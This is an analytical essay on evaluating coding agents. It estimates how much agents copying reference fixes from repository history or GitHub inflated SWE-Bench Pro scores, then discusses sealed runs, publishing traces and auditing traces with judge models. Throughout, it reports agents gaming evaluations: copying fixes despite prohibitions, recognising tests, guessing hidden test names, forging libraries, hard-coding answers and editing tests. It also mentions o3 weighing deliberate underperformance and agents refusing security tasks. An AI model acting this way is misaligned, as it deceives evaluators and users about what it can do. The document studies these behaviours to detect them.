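The open score of 87.1% on 731 tasks is about 637 passes. If 63% of these used a retrieved fix, the agent copied a fix on about 401 tasks and passed the other 236 without one. The sealed score of 73.0% is about 534 passes, or 103 fewer. Suppose the agent passed those 236 tasks again in the sealed run and again failed every task it had failed in the open run. The remaining 298 sealed passes must then come from the 401 tasks on which it had copied, so it could solve about 74% of those tasks without the retrieved fix.

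The results on the other tasks could also have changed by chance. Let $R$ be the number of retrieved passes and $L$ the net loss. Let $a$ be the number of other passes that failed in the sealed run, and $b$ the number of earlier failures that passed. The share of retrieved tasks that the agent solved again is then

$$q = 1 - \frac{L - a + b}{R}$$

| What happened on the other tasks | Retrieved tasks solved again |
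|---|---|
| No change | 298 of 401 (74%) |
| 30 of the other passes failed | 328 of 401 (82%) |
| 15 earlier failures passed | 283 of 401 (71%) |
| All 94 earlier failures passed | 204 of 401 (51%) |

The last row is the lowest possible value, which is very unlikely. Fifteen new passes is more realistic. Dan and colleagues cite SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the benchmark, in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes.

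The estimate also assumes that the audited traces came from the run that scored 87.1% and that the auditor labelled them correctly. If only 300 passes were actually retrievals, the share solved again would be 66% instead of 74%.

The V2 team has a more direct figure because it retested the tasks on which a model had copied. Before the team locked the network, an unnamed frontier model copied reference solutions verbatim from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them (68%). This figure could be too low, because some of the other 114 might also have failed on a second attempt with open access, or too high, if the model found some fixes on other websites. It is still close to the estimate for Opus 4.8, and in both cases the agent seems to have copied many fixes that it did not need.

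How often an agent copies does not by itself determine how much copying inflates its score. An agent that copies on half of its tasks but could solve all of them alone would have no inflation. Under the simplest assumptions, the inflation is the share of all tasks on which the agent copied, multiplied by the share of those copied tasks that it could not solve alone. For Opus 4.8, that is 54.9% × 25.7%, or 14.1 points.

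Claude Opus 5 comes close to that case on V2. With the network open, it contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own repository in 25. But its sealed score is 99.4%, so copying could have added at most 0.6 points. A buyer who wants to know what the model can do needs to know how much copying raised the score, but someone deciding whether to trust an agent with open network access may care more about how often it copies.

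### Why the rates differ so much

Published rates of copying range from 0.1% to 63%. The lowest is CAISI's, from Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, put the rate at over 12%, according to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026).

| Source | Agent and benchmark | What was counted | Rate |
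|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | Claude Opus 4.8, SWE-Bench Pro | Passes with a retrieved fix | 63% |
| Dan and colleagues | Unnamed frontier model, SWE-Bench Pro | Solved tasks with a verbatim copy | 48% of 731 tasks |
| *DoGBench* | Agents on an earlier version | Runs that retrieved the source pull request | 31% |
| Wang and colleagues | 26 agent-model combinations, SusVibes | Runs that found and used the reference code | 16% |
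| ProPakistani | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, SWE-Bench Pro | Reviewed runs that took the fix from history | Over 12% |
| Dan and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, Pro V2 | Runs that contacted a code-hosting site | 5% |
| Hamin and Edelman | Five models, SWE-bench Verified | Runs that passed by using newer code | 0.1% |

The rates differ partly because the teams counted different things. An agent can contact a code-hosting site without copying a fix, and it can copy one from another kind of site. Jain's rate is a share of passes, while most of the others are shares of all runs.

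Models also differ under identical conditions. Gupta and colleagues found these Pro scores with and without the later history:

| Model | With later history | Without it | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 43.4% | 14.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.5% | 55.9% | 0.6 |
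| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | −0.5 |

For most of the 17 models tested, the fall in score was too small to distinguish from chance. Qwen3-Coder Next is the clearest exception, and its score without the later history is close to the 44.3% its developer reports.

The prompt can affect the score as much as the model does. When Gupta and colleagues told Qwen3.6 27B to inspect the project's history before editing, its score with the later history present rose from 51.4% to 66.8%. It had scored 49.7% without the later history. The instruction did not mention cheating, and a developer might reasonably give it to an agent in everyday work. Jain also reports more attempts to copy when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. By contrast, the prompts behind the 16% in the AuraForge study explicitly prohibited retrieving the reference code, but one model still did so in up to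 40% of its runs.

The drop in Opus 4.6's score depended on the whole set-up. The score fell by less than one point in Cursor's study, where sealing closed both the web and the history, but by 6.9 points when Gupta and colleagues removed only the later history. Their scaffold encourages Claude models to use tools often, for example by setting a target of 50 or more tool calls, which may have led the model to explore the history more. Jain concludes that newer models copy far more than older ones. That holds for the Claude models in Cursor's harness, but Opus 4.6's result elsewhere and Opus 5's low rate on V2 show that a model's age is a poor guide to how much it copies.

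Several conditions changed at once for Opus 5. It is a newer model than Opus 4.8, V2's containers no longer held the later history, and V2's instructions state requirements that the original tasks left out, which gives an agent less reason to look for the answer. Nobody has tested these changes separately, so the drop from 63% to 5% does not measure better behaviour.

### What sealing costs honest work

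Sealing can also remove resources that a programmer would legitimately use. Adams and colleagues did not want to discourage agents from reading the source code of dependencies on GitHub. Some issues link to a discussion or a screenshot that the agent can no longer open. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) acknowledges this loss but still bans web access, on the grounds that the risk of leaks is greater. It also bans commands that display history, and where it cannot disable them, it counts any successful run that used them as a failure. That rule is harsher than necessary, since an agent may run them to see why someone wrote a piece of code.

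If losing access to documentation causes some of the fall in score, the fall overstates the effect of copying. Cursor's result for Opus 4.6 suggests that this effect can be small, because the same restrictions lowered that model's score by less than a point on both benchmarks. On V2, at least one system solved every task without the web. But other models and benchmarks may depend more on documentation. Some Terminal-Bench tasks cannot run offline, such as the Zork task, which needs a YouTube video.

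An evaluator can measure how much sealing hurts legitimate performance by running the open condition twice. Some tasks that the agent passed without retrieving the answer will fail by chance when repeated, and the second open run shows how often. If many more of these tasks fail in the sealed run, sealing has probably removed something useful. Supplying an offline copy of the documentation from before the fix would then restore most of what was lost without exposing the answer.

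A different objection is that finding an existing answer is a real skill. Adams and colleagues argue that a test without web search departs from how people use agents. Jain accepts that some evaluations should keep the web and the history open if the score is meant to include that skill.

On these benchmarks, however, the search succeeds mainly because the tasks are old. Every bug has a published fix, which a new bug in a company's own code would not have. An open score therefore indicates little about how well an agent would fix new bugs, even if it searches as a good developer would. Reporting both scores with labels is most useful, because the sealed score applies to new bugs and the open score to problems that someone may already have solved.

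### What a sealed run cannot rule out

Sealing a run does not stop an agent from using fixes it has memorised, and Chen and colleagues found signs of memorised fixes for most Verified tasks. Sealing may make memory more important, because an agent that cannot look up a fix has to rely on what it knows. The sealed score can therefore reflect memory as well as reasoning. Opus 4.8 could apparently solve three quarters of the copied tasks alone, but it may have remembered the fixes for some of them.

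Clean grading misses a forgery in the agent's patch, because the patch is applied in the fresh container too. For example, the agent can write an imitation of a missing library, add it to the project and change the settings so that the code uses it. Dan and colleagues search V2 patches for such settings changes, checksums of packages that the container lacks, and large new folders that resemble outside libraries.

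Sealing also doesn't stop an agent from recognising a test. In one of Cursor's runs, the task was a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug, but the copy of jq in its container was newer than the fix and worked correctly. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution. Snorkel AI (2026) quotes similar remarks from its own benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.8 described its assignment as "a benchmark task with an intentionally introduced bug" and set out to compare the code with the previous commit.

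A container with one commit and no network may itself suggest to an agent that it is being tested, and the agent can still try to guess what the grader checks. In another Senior SWE-Bench run, GPT-5.5 planned to accept several alternative names for the same setting so that its code would work with whichever one the hidden tests used. This approach needs no leaked answer, and the resulting code would pass in a fresh container.

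## What cannot be checked when the execution traces are missing

Researchers who measured copying on SWE-Bench Pro could read the agents' traces or run the agents again. Most people who read a score can do neither, and how much they can check depends on what the evaluator published, which ranges from a single percentage to every command the agent ran.

### What a complete trace holds

Kirgis and colleagues divide a trace into inputs, execution and outputs. Inputs are everything the agent has before it acts. Execution is every step from then until the agent decides it has finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. Outputs are the submission and its grading. Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include what the grader received, the rules it applied and its decision, because graders make mistakes too.

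| Part of the trace | What it contains | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Task text, rules, system prompt, tools, starting state of the environment | Whether the task was clear, and whether the agent broke a rule it had received |
| Execution | The model's reasoning, tool calls, results and error messages | Whether the agent derived the fix or copied it, and whether a broken tool held it back |
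| Submission | The final patch or answer, and the reason the run stopped | Whether the agent finished, gave up or ran out of time |
| Grading | The grader's input, rules and decision | Whether the grade matches the work |

A trace can omit instructions the agent received, and the omission is easy to overlook. The benchmark supplies the task text and the scaffold supplies the tools, but the company that provides the model may add its own instructions, which a log saved by the scaffold may lack. The missing instructions matter when judging whether the agent broke the rules, though they may not matter when checking only whether it wrote tests for its code.

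Suppose two agents submit the same correct patch for the SymPy task in which `kernS` crashed. One ran the function on the failing input, read the error, found the path on which `kern` had no value, and corrected it. The other listed the project's later commits, opened the one that mentioned `kernS`, and copied the change. Both patches pass every test, so the two agents get the same grade. Only the execution trace would show that the second agent copied the fix and may be unable to fix a new bug.

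A third agent could submit the same patch and fail because the grader crashed. This kind of crash occurred in 13 runs on Pro V2, where the scaffold and the grader had different versions of Node. Kirgis and colleagues give two more examples of scores that were too low for reasons unrelated to the model. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying AI systems, raised performance on a cybersecurity evaluation by 10% just by installing Python packages that the default scaffold lacked. On METR's HCAST tasks, a scoring bug understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%.

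### What a pass or fail leaves out

Kirgis and colleagues argue that pass rates alone cannot support claims about what an agent can do, how useful it will be, or whether it is safe to deploy. They read hundreds of traces and compared the problems they found with reports from several evaluation organisations.

A benchmark score can overstate or understate an agent's capability. Some agents were supposed to answer questions through web research but found the benchmark's dataset online and copied the answers. In a cybersecurity evaluation, the UK's AI Security Institute found that some models refused tasks, either openly or by ceasing to engage, and the grader counted each refusal as a failure. A reader who saw only the score would have concluded that the models lacked the skill.

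How useful an agent is depends on why it fails. If most failures on a web navigation benchmark come from pop-ups and CAPTCHAs (tests that websites use to block automated visitors), removing those obstacles could make the agent much more useful, but not if the failures come from poor planning. The pass rate could be the same in both cases. A low pass rate can also hide progress. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, some agents wrote tests, which was associated with better intermediate results, but too few runs succeeded overall for the final scores to reflect this.

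Safety is the hardest of the three to judge from outcomes. An agent that fails because of a syntax error and one that fails by deleting a branch of the project's history both score zero. Problems can also go unnoticed when a model succeeds. In one evaluation, OpenAI's o3 considered deliberately underperforming but then answered honestly, so its answer looked the same as one from a model that had never considered it.

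These examples show that such errors happen, but not how often. Answer retrieval was rare in CAISI's runs on Verified and common in Cursor's runs on Pro, but readers could not tell this from the resolve rates.

### Faults in half of τ-Bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues test their argument on τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark of 50 customer service tasks from the company Sierra. The agent talks to a simulated customer, played by another language model. It looks up and changes bookings in a database, and it must follow the airline's written policy. The usual score, written pass∧5, estimates how often an agent would succeed on all of five attempts at a task:

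$$\text{pass}\wedge 5 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{\binom{c_i}{5}}{\binom{n_i}{5}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks, $n_i$ is the number of attempts at task $i$, and $c_i$ is the number that succeeded. Each fraction is the chance that five attempts picked at random from the $n_i$ were all successes. An agent with an independent 80% chance of success on each attempt would pass all five only 33% of the time (0.8^5).

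The researchers had traces from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They first looked for tasks on which fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded, or on which the stronger models did relatively badly. They used what they saw to write criteria for a faulty task. Two AI judges applied these to the traces, and the researchers then checked every task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50:

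| Type of fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key conflicts with the policy | 9 | The key expects a cancellation that the policy forbids |
| Ambiguous instructions | 8 | The simulated customer confuses the direction of a flight |
| Database or grading error | 8 | The tool for upgrading a seat changes the price but not the cabin |

Excluding those tasks raised the models' average pass∧5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. Since the faulty tasks made up half the set, their average must have been about 1.6%, which means even strong agents almost never passed them reliably.

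The doubling alone doesn't show that the tasks were faulty, because the search started with tasks that agents nearly always failed, and removing the hardest half of any test raises the average. Removing any 25 tasks could have raised this benchmark's average to at most 41.6%, so the excluded tasks were close to the lowest-scoring half. The evidence of faults comes from the checks on each task. An independent review by Amazon researchers flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the 25, which supports most of those checks.

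The 40.0% is also a score on the remaining tasks, not on all 50 after repair. When Kirgis and colleagues say that the original benchmark understated capability by about half, they assume that the faulty tasks would be about as hard as the others once repaired.

A reader could have found some of these faults without an execution trace by comparing the answer key with the policy. Others appear only when the benchmark runs. In one task, the simulated customer departed from its instructions and booked a new flight. In another, the grader marked the agent's correct actions wrong because of a programming error.

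The traces also showed a difference between models with similar scores. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to press for something the policy forbids. An AI judge counted how often the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass∧5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and both models are old. Still, an airline choosing between them would want to know about this difference, which their scores do not show.

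### Two objections

Kirgis and colleagues accept that a better benchmark could in principle remove the need to read traces, because a pass would mean what it should if the tasks, environment and grader were all sound. But they doubt that anyone can build such a benchmark. As tasks become longer and more open, agents find routes that the designers did not foresee.

SWE-bench's maintainers learned of the repository history loophole from a report of what agents had done in particular runs. Reading traces is one of the main ways designers discover what to fix, so it is part of building a better benchmark.

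Kirgis and colleagues argue that the other objection, that only outcomes matter, confuses an evaluation with actual use. According to this objection, resourcefulness in reaching the right result by an unexpected route is also a capability, and evaluators can test safety separately. They reply that a benchmark result is valuable because it helps predict other results, unlike a result in actual use, which is valuable in itself. An unexpected route that works only on the benchmark makes that prediction wrong.

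This reply is convincing when the test differs from the intended use, but less so when the two are nearly the same. A company that tries an agent on its own unsolved bugs and has its engineers review each patch already has most of the evidence it needs, although it would still want to know whether the agent deleted anything while fixing a bug.

Comparing an open run with a sealed one shows how much copying raised a score, without anyone reading a trace. For questions like this, Kirgis and colleagues' claim that trace analysis is necessary for trustworthy evaluation is too strong. But the comparison requires access to the same model and scaffold and enough money to run everything twice.

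### What verdicts and patches make possible

Outsiders can check a good deal without a full trace. If an evaluator lists which tasks each system passed, anyone can compare two systems task by task. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) did this for 254 SWE-bench submissions without running a model. The two leading entries on the Verified leaderboard each resolved 396 of the 500 tasks. They solved 378 tasks in common, and each solved 18 that the other failed. From the scores alone, a reader could tell only that each solved between 0 and 104 tasks that the other failed. The paper also compared the 29 pairs of adjacent entries in the top 30 and found no significant difference within any pair.

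Such a comparison assumes the grades are correct. To check them, outsiders also need the patches. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) regraded the patches that submitters had published for Verified and for SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, using more thorough tests. GPT-4o read each issue, the existing tests and the project's code, chose where new tests belonged, and wrote them. The researchers ran these tests on the reference patch and the agents' patches. When the results differed, two of the researchers examined the case by hand to decide whether the original tests had been too weak.

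One task came from seaborn, a charting library. The issue is a request to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in either of two columns, x and y. The original test covers only rows where both values are missing. A patch from an IBM agent passed that test but stopped with an error when only x had a missing value.

Yu and colleagues also found a fault in the harness's parser, which reads the log after the tests run and extracts each test's name and result. When an entry ran over two lines, the parser could take the wrong text as the name. In one Django task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as a test name. More than half of the tasks in each benchmark had errors of this kind in their lists of tests. The researchers corrected the parser and the lists.

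| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with published patches | 44 | 45 |
| Tasks with inadequate tests | 23 of 300 | 26 of 500 |
| Passing patches on those tasks that the new tests showed to be wrong | 170 of 599 | 92 of 584 |
| Wrong patches found with the corrected parser | 64 | 79 |
| All wrong passes, without double counting | 176 | 169 |
| Agents whose rank changed | 18 (40.9%) | 11 (24.4%) |

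The large rank changes came from small corrections, which remove about four passes per agent, or 1.3 percentage points on Lite and 0.8 on Verified. Ranks moved because many agents had nearly the same score. At the top of Verified, Amazon's Q Developer Agent led an agent called devlo by 55.0% to 54.2%, but they tied at 53.6% after Amazon's agent lost seven passes and devlo lost three. The rank changes are better evidence that the ranks were fragile than that the scores were badly wrong.

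The method works only on tasks that at least one agent had solved, so it could miss weak tests on other tasks. Yu and colleagues also had to leave out agents whose submitters had not published their patches. Even for the agents they included, they could not tell from regrading where a patch came from.

Other researchers can also reuse published records instead of doing new runs. For example, *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) uses 107 existing submissions to Verified.

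### Who publishes what

SWE-bench has the fullest public record. Its submission page says the project keeps all official leaderboard submissions in a repository called `experiments`, which also holds the rules. According to SourcePulse's *experiments*, a summary of that repository, each submission must include patches, test logs, a description of the system and readable traces of the agent's steps. Submitters do not have to release their code.

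According to the summary, the Verified and Multilingual leaderboards have since 18 November 2025 accepted new entries only from academic teams and research institutions with open-source methods and a peer-reviewed publication. This makes new entries easier to examine, but it excludes the companies that had submitted most of the old ones. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) counted 133 entries on Verified in September 2025, 74 of them from industry.

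As a result, the highest scores are no longer in the public record. In July 2026 the best entry Liu and colleagues could analyse scored 79.2%, whereas Anthropic had reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview three months earlier. The SWE-bench team partly fills this gap by running some models itself, and its site marks the runs it performed or checked.

The older entries vary in how much they reveal. Martinez and Franch found that 61.6% of the Verified entries and 67% of the Lite entries used open-source systems. On Verified, the share was 97% for entries from single academic institutions, 45% for small companies and 32% for publicly traded ones. For 18 Verified entries, they could not find the underlying model named in any source they checked, including blog posts and papers. Liu and colleagues relied on the leaderboard's own data files and found a usable model label for only 61 of 134 entries.

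Even a complete trace of a submitted run leaves out the runs that nobody submitted. Martinez and Franch point out that a team can try several models and enter only the best result, so the leaderboard would not show how much the scores varied. They cite Princeton University as a better example because its team entered the same scaffold with 21 different models.

Outside SWE-bench's leaderboards, practice differs by benchmark and by company:

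| Score | What outsiders can examine | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench leaderboards | Patches, test logs and traces | The submitter's code, in many older entries |
| SWE-Bench Pro, original public set | Tasks and a collection of traces | Runs that other companies report themselves |
| SWE-Bench Pro, private set | Overall scores | Tasks and the startups' code |
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks and logs from leaderboard runs | Runs that companies report themselves |
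| Launch scores on public benchmarks | Tasks and the company's description of its set-up | Usually the traces |
| Companies' internal benchmarks | Scores chosen by the company | Tasks, graders and traces |

The original SWE-Bench Pro's description on Harbor, a site that hosts agent benchmarks, links to public traces in Docent, a tool for searching them. Kirgis and colleagues report that Terminal-Bench has also begun to release logs with its results. Scale cannot release traces for SWE-Bench Pro's private set without exposing its partners' code.

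Published Pro scores are hard to interpret without details of the set-up. On Scale Labs' standardised leaderboard in October 2026, the highest score on the public set was 61.5%, by Muse Spark 1.1. The highest vendor-reported score was 89.9%, for Claude Opus 5.5. Some of the gap may reflect a difference in skill between the two models. The rest could come from the scaffold, the effort setting or retrieved fixes, and readers cannot tell from the two percentages how much each contributed.

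Results in launch announcements are harder to check. OpenAI says it reports results on both external and internal benchmarks with each new model. Kirgis and colleagues complain that developers ask the public to trust such results "without evidence" when they release models. Outsiders can rerun the external benchmarks once a model is on sale, but not the internal ones.

Ganhotra gives three examples of internal benchmarks. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without describing the tasks or how it had vetted them. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.7 only with its own previous model on an internal coding evaluation. Cursor featured its own CursorBench when it launched Composer 2.5. An internal benchmark may well be better than a public one, since its tasks are less likely to have leaked. But while the tasks and tests are secret, outsiders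 cannot check whether the tests are too strict or the tasks favour the company's own model.

### Why evaluators withhold traces

Kirgis and colleagues expect benchmark creators and developers to resist publishing execution traces, citing contamination, trade secrets and privacy. Each reason is stronger for some benchmarks than for others.

Publishing traces of private tasks carries a serious risk of contamination, because a trace contains the task, much of the relevant code and often a working solution. Verified's issues and fixes have been public for years, so its traces expose less that is new. They still add some risk, because a log of test results can reveal what the hidden tests require. Agents can also search traces for answers. In the DoGBench audit, some agents copied from other agents' earlier runs.

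Trade secrets matter most to companies that sell agents. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025) argued that light disclosure rules broaden participation by letting companies show what their technology can do while protecting their intellectual property. Traces can reveal a scaffold's prompts and methods, and they are also useful training data. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026), for example, is a collection made for distillation, which means training one model on another's output. A company that publishes its best agent's traces may therefore help competitors build a similar one.

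Privacy is a smaller obstacle to publishing traces when the tasks come from public code. *Open-SWE-Traces* used only projects with permissive licences and ran automated filters to remove personal information and credentials. Such filters can miss things, but they make large-scale publication practical. They would not help with a private codebase, where the code is confidential.

Redacting the system prompt can also leave a reviewer unsure which rules applied, and redacting the model's reasoning makes it harder to tell whether the agent knew it was taking a shortcut. But a company could withhold the reasoning and still let outsiders check for the most common kinds of answer retrieval, because commands and network requests would reveal much of the copying that Cursor found.

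Where redaction would remove too much, Kirgis and colleagues suggest gated access, in which independent evaluators read the traces without making them public. This could address all three concerns, but readers would have to trust the evaluator. That trust is easier to justify if the developer does not choose which traces the evaluator sees or which findings the evaluator publishes. Kirgis and colleagues want this kind of access to be the default for model launches and major leaderboards.

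They also think evaluators neglect traces because studying them well takes time and money, and evaluators who skip the work face few consequences. They therefore call for common log formats and better tools to make this work faster and less expensive, and for a public register of each benchmark's known problems.

### An audit trail for every leaderboard

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for anyone who publishes scores. Each score would come with a record of how people reviewed the tasks, which tasks they removed, and which details the tests require but the instructions omit, such as a function's name. The record would also cover the precautions against leaks and the remaining uncertainty. If some tasks are known to be faulty, it would include a second score on the cleaner tasks.

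Even OpenAI's critical audits fall short of this standard. The company announced that about 30% of Pro's public tasks were broken, but Ganhotra notes that it did not publish its verdict on each task. Other researchers therefore could not remove the broken tasks and recalculate existing scores, or check the reviewers' judgments. Publishing the list would have had little downside, since the tasks were already public.

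Company footnotes are another partial substitute for missing traces. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it added a note to the model's SWE-bench Pro score saying that laboratories had seen evidence of memorisation. Anthropic included a similar note about three versions of SWE-bench when it launched Claude Opus 4.7. These notes are a reason for caution, but readers also need a score that excludes the suspect tasks to judge how much difference memorisation might make.

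Most of Ganhotra's trail concerns the benchmark, whereas a trace concerns one run. Readers need both, because even a complete account of the tasks would not reveal that a particular agent had downloaded the fixes, and traces would not include the tasks that reviewers had removed beforehand. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to internal benchmarks. Gated access would help most there, because an outside evaluator could examine the tasks and the runs and report on them while both stayed private.

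## How to audit traces, and how far to trust the audit

One evaluation can produce thousands of traces, far more than people can read, so auditors usually have a language model, called a judge, label most of them. The judge itself makes mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues give four principles for auditing traces: choosing what the audit should establish, confirming that the record is complete, getting labels that people have checked, and measuring how the labels relate to the outcomes. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) breaks the same process into smaller steps, from defining the purpose and organising the logs to validating the judge and using the results.

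### Choosing a claim and checking the record

The claim determines which of the judge's mistakes matter most. To find out whether a coding agent ever deletes a database, a few confirmed incidents are enough. People can check every alarm by hand, so the judge should miss as little as possible, even if it raises many false alarms. To find out how much reward hacking raised a score, the audit has to estimate a rate, which both missed hacks and false alarms will distort.

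An audit needs a more specific question than "Did the agent cheat?" On SWE-Bench Pro, a better question would be what share of passing runs submitted a fix that the agent had found online or in later commits.

The traces must then contain the evidence for that question, including the agent's full instructions, the grades and the tool outputs. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests. Its error messages displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the agent that it was in a test. Researchers noticed this only later.

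Dubois and colleagues remove empty and incomplete runs before the analysis. An auditor should report how many runs this removes, because an audit should find runs that crashed while the agent was tampering with the grader. They also suggest giving the judge information the agent didn't have, such as the intended solution, which for answer retrieval would be the reference patch.

### Writing a rubric from real traces

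A rubric is a written procedure for labeling traces. Before writing one, auditors should read some traces, including passes and failures, and short and long runs. Dubois and colleagues also recommend looking for oddities, such as a pass after suspiciously few steps or an agent that solves hard tasks but fails easy ones.

Their own example began with unexpectedly low scores on Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges. They read the low-scoring runs and found that some agents were refusing to carry out key steps. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" caught a few of these runs, but other agents refused in different words. So the researchers wrote a rubric with four labels: no refusal; partial refusal followed by real progress; indirect refusal, in which the agent avoids the task without saying so; and persistent refusal.

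A rubric for answer retrieval needs equally clear boundaries. It might count a run as retrieval if the agent opened a page or later commit containing the fix and then submitted essentially the same change. Listing the project's history or reading a dependency's source code would not count. Examples of both kinds of run help the judge, and with an "other" label the judge can flag tricks the auditor did not foresee.

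Dubois and colleagues advise asking the judge to explain its decision before giving a label and to cite the relevant lines, since judges sometimes report content that isn't in the trace. Judges may also start doing the task instead of grading it. They tend to miss material in the middle of long traces, so splitting the trace can help. But splitting can also hide answer retrieval, because the agent may download a fix early and submit it much later.

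### Checking the judge against people

People should next label a sample of traces without seeing the judge's labels. The sample has to include traces the judge did not flag, or they won't find what the judge misses. It should also exclude traces used to write the rubric, since a rubric can fit its own examples well and work poorly on others.

The Cybench judge agreed with the human label on 99.0% of a 400-sample validation set. While reviewing the results, Dubois and colleagues noticed that some agents had given up by claiming the challenge was unsolvable. They added this behaviour to the definition of indirect refusal and compared the judge with the validation set again. The change was sensible, but the second comparison was not independent because they had revised the rubric after seeing those traces. Measuring how well the new rubric works requires fresh traces. Auditors also need to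 repeat the validation when they switch judge models, because a different model may apply the same rubric differently.

### When half the alarms are false

Even an accurate judge can badly overstate how often a rare behaviour occurs. Suppose an evaluation has 2,000 runs and the agent reward hacked in 100 of them. The judge catches 90% of the hacks and wrongly flags 5% of the clean runs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
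|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean runs | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| Total | 185 | 1,815 | 2,000 |

More than half of the 185 flags are false alarms, and the flagged share, 9.25%, is nearly twice the true rate of 5%. The judge labels 94.75% of the runs correctly, but a judge that never flagged anything would be right 95% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a judge when hacks are rare.

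If the auditor knows the judge's error rates, a simple correction recovers the true rate. Let $f$ be the share of runs that the judge flags, $c$ the share of hacks that it catches, and $a$ the share of clean runs that it wrongly flags. The estimated true rate $p$ is then

$$p = \frac{f - a}{c - a} = \frac{0.0925 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 0.05$$

The auditor can only estimate $c$ and $a$. If the judge flagged 10 of 200 runs that people had confirmed were clean, the estimate of $a$ would be 5%, with a 95% interval of about 2.7% to 9.0%. Putting those two limits into the formula gives true rates of 7.5% and 0.4%, respectively. A validation set that seems large may therefore leave the rate of a rare behaviour almost unknown.

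It is usually better to have people review every flag. Here they would read 185 traces, confirm 90 hacks and discard the false alarms, leaving only the misses to estimate. They could estimate these by reading a random sample of the unflagged traces, but a sample of 200 would contain none of the 10 missed hacks almost a third of the time. If they found none, up to 1.5% of the unflagged runs, or about 27, could plausibly still be hacks.

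The invented numbers are not extreme. Gabor and colleagues cite an evaluation of GPT-5 in which METR found 18 reward hacks in 789 runs. They also cite a judge that missed 16.7% of hacks and had a 4.6% false alarm rate. At those rates, the judge would catch 15 of the 18 hacks and wrongly flag about 35 clean runs.

When hacking is common, misses matter more than false alarms. Cursor's auditor labelled 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's passing runs on SWE-Bench Pro as answer retrieval. If that auditor had the same error rates as the invented judge, the corrected figure would be 68%.

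### Relating the labels to the score

Once the labels are reliable, the auditor can compare how often hacks occur in passing and failing runs. A hack inflates the resolve rate only if the run passed, because failed runs add nothing to it.

Suppose that 1,230 of the 2,000 runs passed, for a score of 61.5%, and that only 30 of the 100 hacks were in passing runs. Even if the agent could not have solved any of those 30 tasks honestly, its score without the hacks would be 60.0%, so a hacking rate of 5% inflated the score by at most 1.5 points. An auditor who trusted the judge and counted every flagged pass as a failure would reject 27 of those hacks and 60 honest passes, and report a score of about 57%.

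Gabor and colleagues saw unsuccessful hacking in EvilGenie, their set of programming problems with editable tests. On the clearly stated problems, Claude Sonnet 4 hard-coded answers in three runs. Two failed the tests the agent could see and the third failed the held-out tests, so none would have passed the full set. The agent had typically hard-coded answers for only a few of the test cases, and in many of these runs it went back to trying to solve the problem properly.

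An agent that tries to edit the tests and fails may succeed on a system with weaker protection, so a safety audit should count the attempt. A failed hack can also lower a score if the agent gave up on an honest solution that would have worked.

The auditor may also want to know whether hacking makes success more likely. Kirgis and colleagues suggest starting with a risk ratio, the pass rate of runs with the behaviour divided by the pass rate of runs without it. In the example, 30% of the runs with hacking passed, compared with 63% of the clean runs, a ratio of about 0.48. Agents may hack mainly on tasks they cannot solve, so this ratio doesn't show that hacking hurts their chances. Controlling for the task and model reduces this problem, but a causal claim needs an experiment, such as rerunning the same tasks with the shortcut closed.

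### How well judges detect reward hacking

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested judges on TRACE, a collection of 517 traces. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the traces, which are conversations between a user and a coding assistant, averaging 26 turns. They cover 54 types of hack, from altering tests to padding code with comments. The instructions called for subtle hacks that emerge gradually, and for clean traces that take some effort to recognise as clean. Three software engineers reviewed the generated traces, and roughly 81% passed. Of the 517 that were kept, 268 contain a hack and 249 do not.

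The judges saw either one trace at a time or a group of five or ten. GPT-5.2 did best, scoring 45% on single traces and 63% when it could compare several.

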